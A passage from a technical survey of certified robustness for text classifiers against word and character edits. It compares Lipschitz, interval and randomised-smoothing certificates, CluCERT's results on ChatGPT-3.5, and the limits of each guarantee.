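| AG-News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 | 69.95 | 48.78 | 16.06 | 14.57 | 0.73 |
| IMDB | 60.60 | 46.73 | 37.57 | 8.67 | 0.87 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 88.67 | 87.33 | 87.33 | 71.33 |

The exhaustive check gives the true worst-case accuracy for one edit. About 23% of all the AG-News texts are classified correctly and robustly but have no LipsLev certificate. Intervals certify fewer texts than LipsLev on AG-News and far more on IMDB. The comparison is somewhat unfair to intervals, because Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained all of these networks for LipsLev. Training with intervals was impractical, since a single text can have up to 85,686 variants at one edit.

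LipsLev's main advantage is speed. It needs one pass through the network, which took about 0.01 seconds per AG-News article, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check and 32 for the interval method. The interval method had to run part of the network on every variant and couldn't handle two edits.

The low accuracy on unaltered texts is a serious drawback. Adding convolutional layers lowered both accuracies. Also, very few synonym swaps can be made with only two character edits. In the review about funeral directors, changing "laughs" to "laughing" takes three edits, and changing "belated" to "overdue" takes six.

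However, the same layer constants could certify word swaps. For a network that reads word vectors, the bound would replace E times the number of edits with the sum of the distances between each swapped word's vector and its replacement's. The margin could then fall by at most ‖w_y − w_k‖ · K times that sum. No one appears to have tested this version.

### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing turns an existing classifier into a new one that makes many random changes to a text, runs the original classifier on each result and returns the most frequent label. *SAFER* uses random synonym swaps. If an attacker replaces some words with synonyms, the altered text produces many of the same random variants as the original, so how often each label appears can't change much. This argument depends only on the classifier's outputs, so it works for BERT as well as for small networks.

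A version that hides words instead of swapping them makes the calculation easy to follow. Suppose a text has n words and the classifier sees only s of them, chosen at random. An attacker changes d words. If none of the changed words is visible, the classifier receives the same input as before. The probability that at least one is visible is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. No label's share of the votes can change by more than Δ. With two classes, the majority label is safe if its share exceeds 1/2 + Δ.

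In a 20-word text with two words left visible, changing three words gives Δ = 0.28, and changing four gives Δ = 0.37. A label that wins 85% of the votes is therefore safe against any three changes but not against four. Showing more words usually improves accuracy but weakens the guarantee. With ten visible words, a single change gives Δ = 0.5, so nothing can be certified.

There are too many choices of visible words to try them all, so the true share has to be estimated from a sample. If 850 of 1,000 random versions receive the same label, a standard 95% confidence interval puts the true share above about 82.6%. This still certifies three changes, but the sample could be unrepresentative, so the guarantee holds only with the stated confidence. The guarantee covers the majority vote, not the original classifier.

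### Certified results from smoothing

The method in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* smooths the network's internal representation of the text. Its certified accuracy was 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp reviews, 7.2 and 6.8 points above the next best method. The paper also reports that making SAFER's noise strong enough to add some robustness lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 96% to 82%. It attributes the loss to noise that links words with unrelated meanings, much as chains of neighbours connect "good" to "bad".

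*Text-CRS* (2023) extends smoothing beyond synonyms. It has a separate kind of noise for each of four operations (substituting, reordering, inserting and deleting words). One of these kinds covers all four operations.

Smoothing can also do worse than a Lipschitz certificate. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied RS-Del, which randomly deletes characters, to their own networks. On AG-News, RS-Del certified 4.60% of texts for one edit, compared with 38.80% for LipsLev. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered texts to 48.20%. On SST-2, RS-Del certified 22.40% of texts and LipsLev 14.57%. The networks were at a disadvantage with RS-Del because they had not been trained on texts with most characters missing.

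### Certificates for large language models

Smoothing needs no access to a model's weights, so researchers have applied it to commercial language models. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 2,000 examples from each of three datasets, with 1,000 random variants per example. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The method then replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms, discards variants whose meaning has changed and takes a majority vote over the rest.

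The table gives the average number of word changes that the reported certificates cover. RanMASK hides words, and SelfDenoise uses a language model to fill in the hidden ones. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Method | SST-2 | AG-News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The CluCERT figures are better read as estimates than as guarantees. Wang and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor γ, meant to bound how often a visible change alters the label. Their proof requires the worst-case value of γ, but in the experiments they replace it with the winning label's share of the votes, assuming that both are roughly independent of the changed words. In the 20-word example, this would raise the certified number of changes from three to four.

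The synonym step also violates the proof's assumption that a changed word has no effect while it is hidden. The assumption holds if a blank replaces the word, but a synonym depends on the hidden word, so an attacker who changes the word also changes its replacement. In addition, the certificate counts changes to the shortened text, but a change to the full text could lead the language model to keep different words.

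### What each certificate covers

The table compares the methods as their authors describe them. The entries in the growth bound row hold if the method uses the margin test and a matrix that covers the whole text.

| Method | Changes covered | Type of guarantee | Needs the attacker's synonym list | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth bounds | Word substitutions | Deterministic | For certificates, but not for training | No published certificates |
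| Interval bound propagation | Word substitutions and some typos | Deterministic | Yes | Small convolutional, LSTM and attention models |
| ARC | A chosen list of text changes, including some that alter the length | Deterministic | Yes, for substitutions | LSTMs |
| LipsLev | Any character insertions, deletions and replacements, up to a fixed number | Deterministic | No | Small convolutional networks |
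| *SAFER* | Word substitutions | Probabilistic | Yes | Any classifier, including BERT |
| *Text-CRS* | Word substitutions, reorderings, insertions and deletions | Probabilistic | Yes, for substitutions | Several types of classifier |
| CluCERT | Any substitutions, up to a fixed number of words | Probabilistic, with further approximations | No | Large language models |

Guarantees tend to be weaker for larger models. Deterministic certificates have mostly been computed for small networks, while the methods that handle large language models must run the model hundreds or thousands of times per text. CluCERT's experiment on one dataset could require up to two million queries to ChatGPT-3.5.

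A certificate that works without a synonym list protects against more attackers, but it can also require the wrong behaviour. If a label must stay the same under any three word changes, it must stay the same when "good" is replaced with "bad" or when a "not" is replaced with a word that removes the negation. In a short review, such a change should often alter the label. This may partly explain why the certified numbers are lower for SST-2 than for AG-News. Wang and colleagues point out that SST-2 texts are short and depend on a few emotional words. A synonym list avoids this conflict if its entries preserve the meaning, but the certificate then doesn't cover words that the list leaves out.
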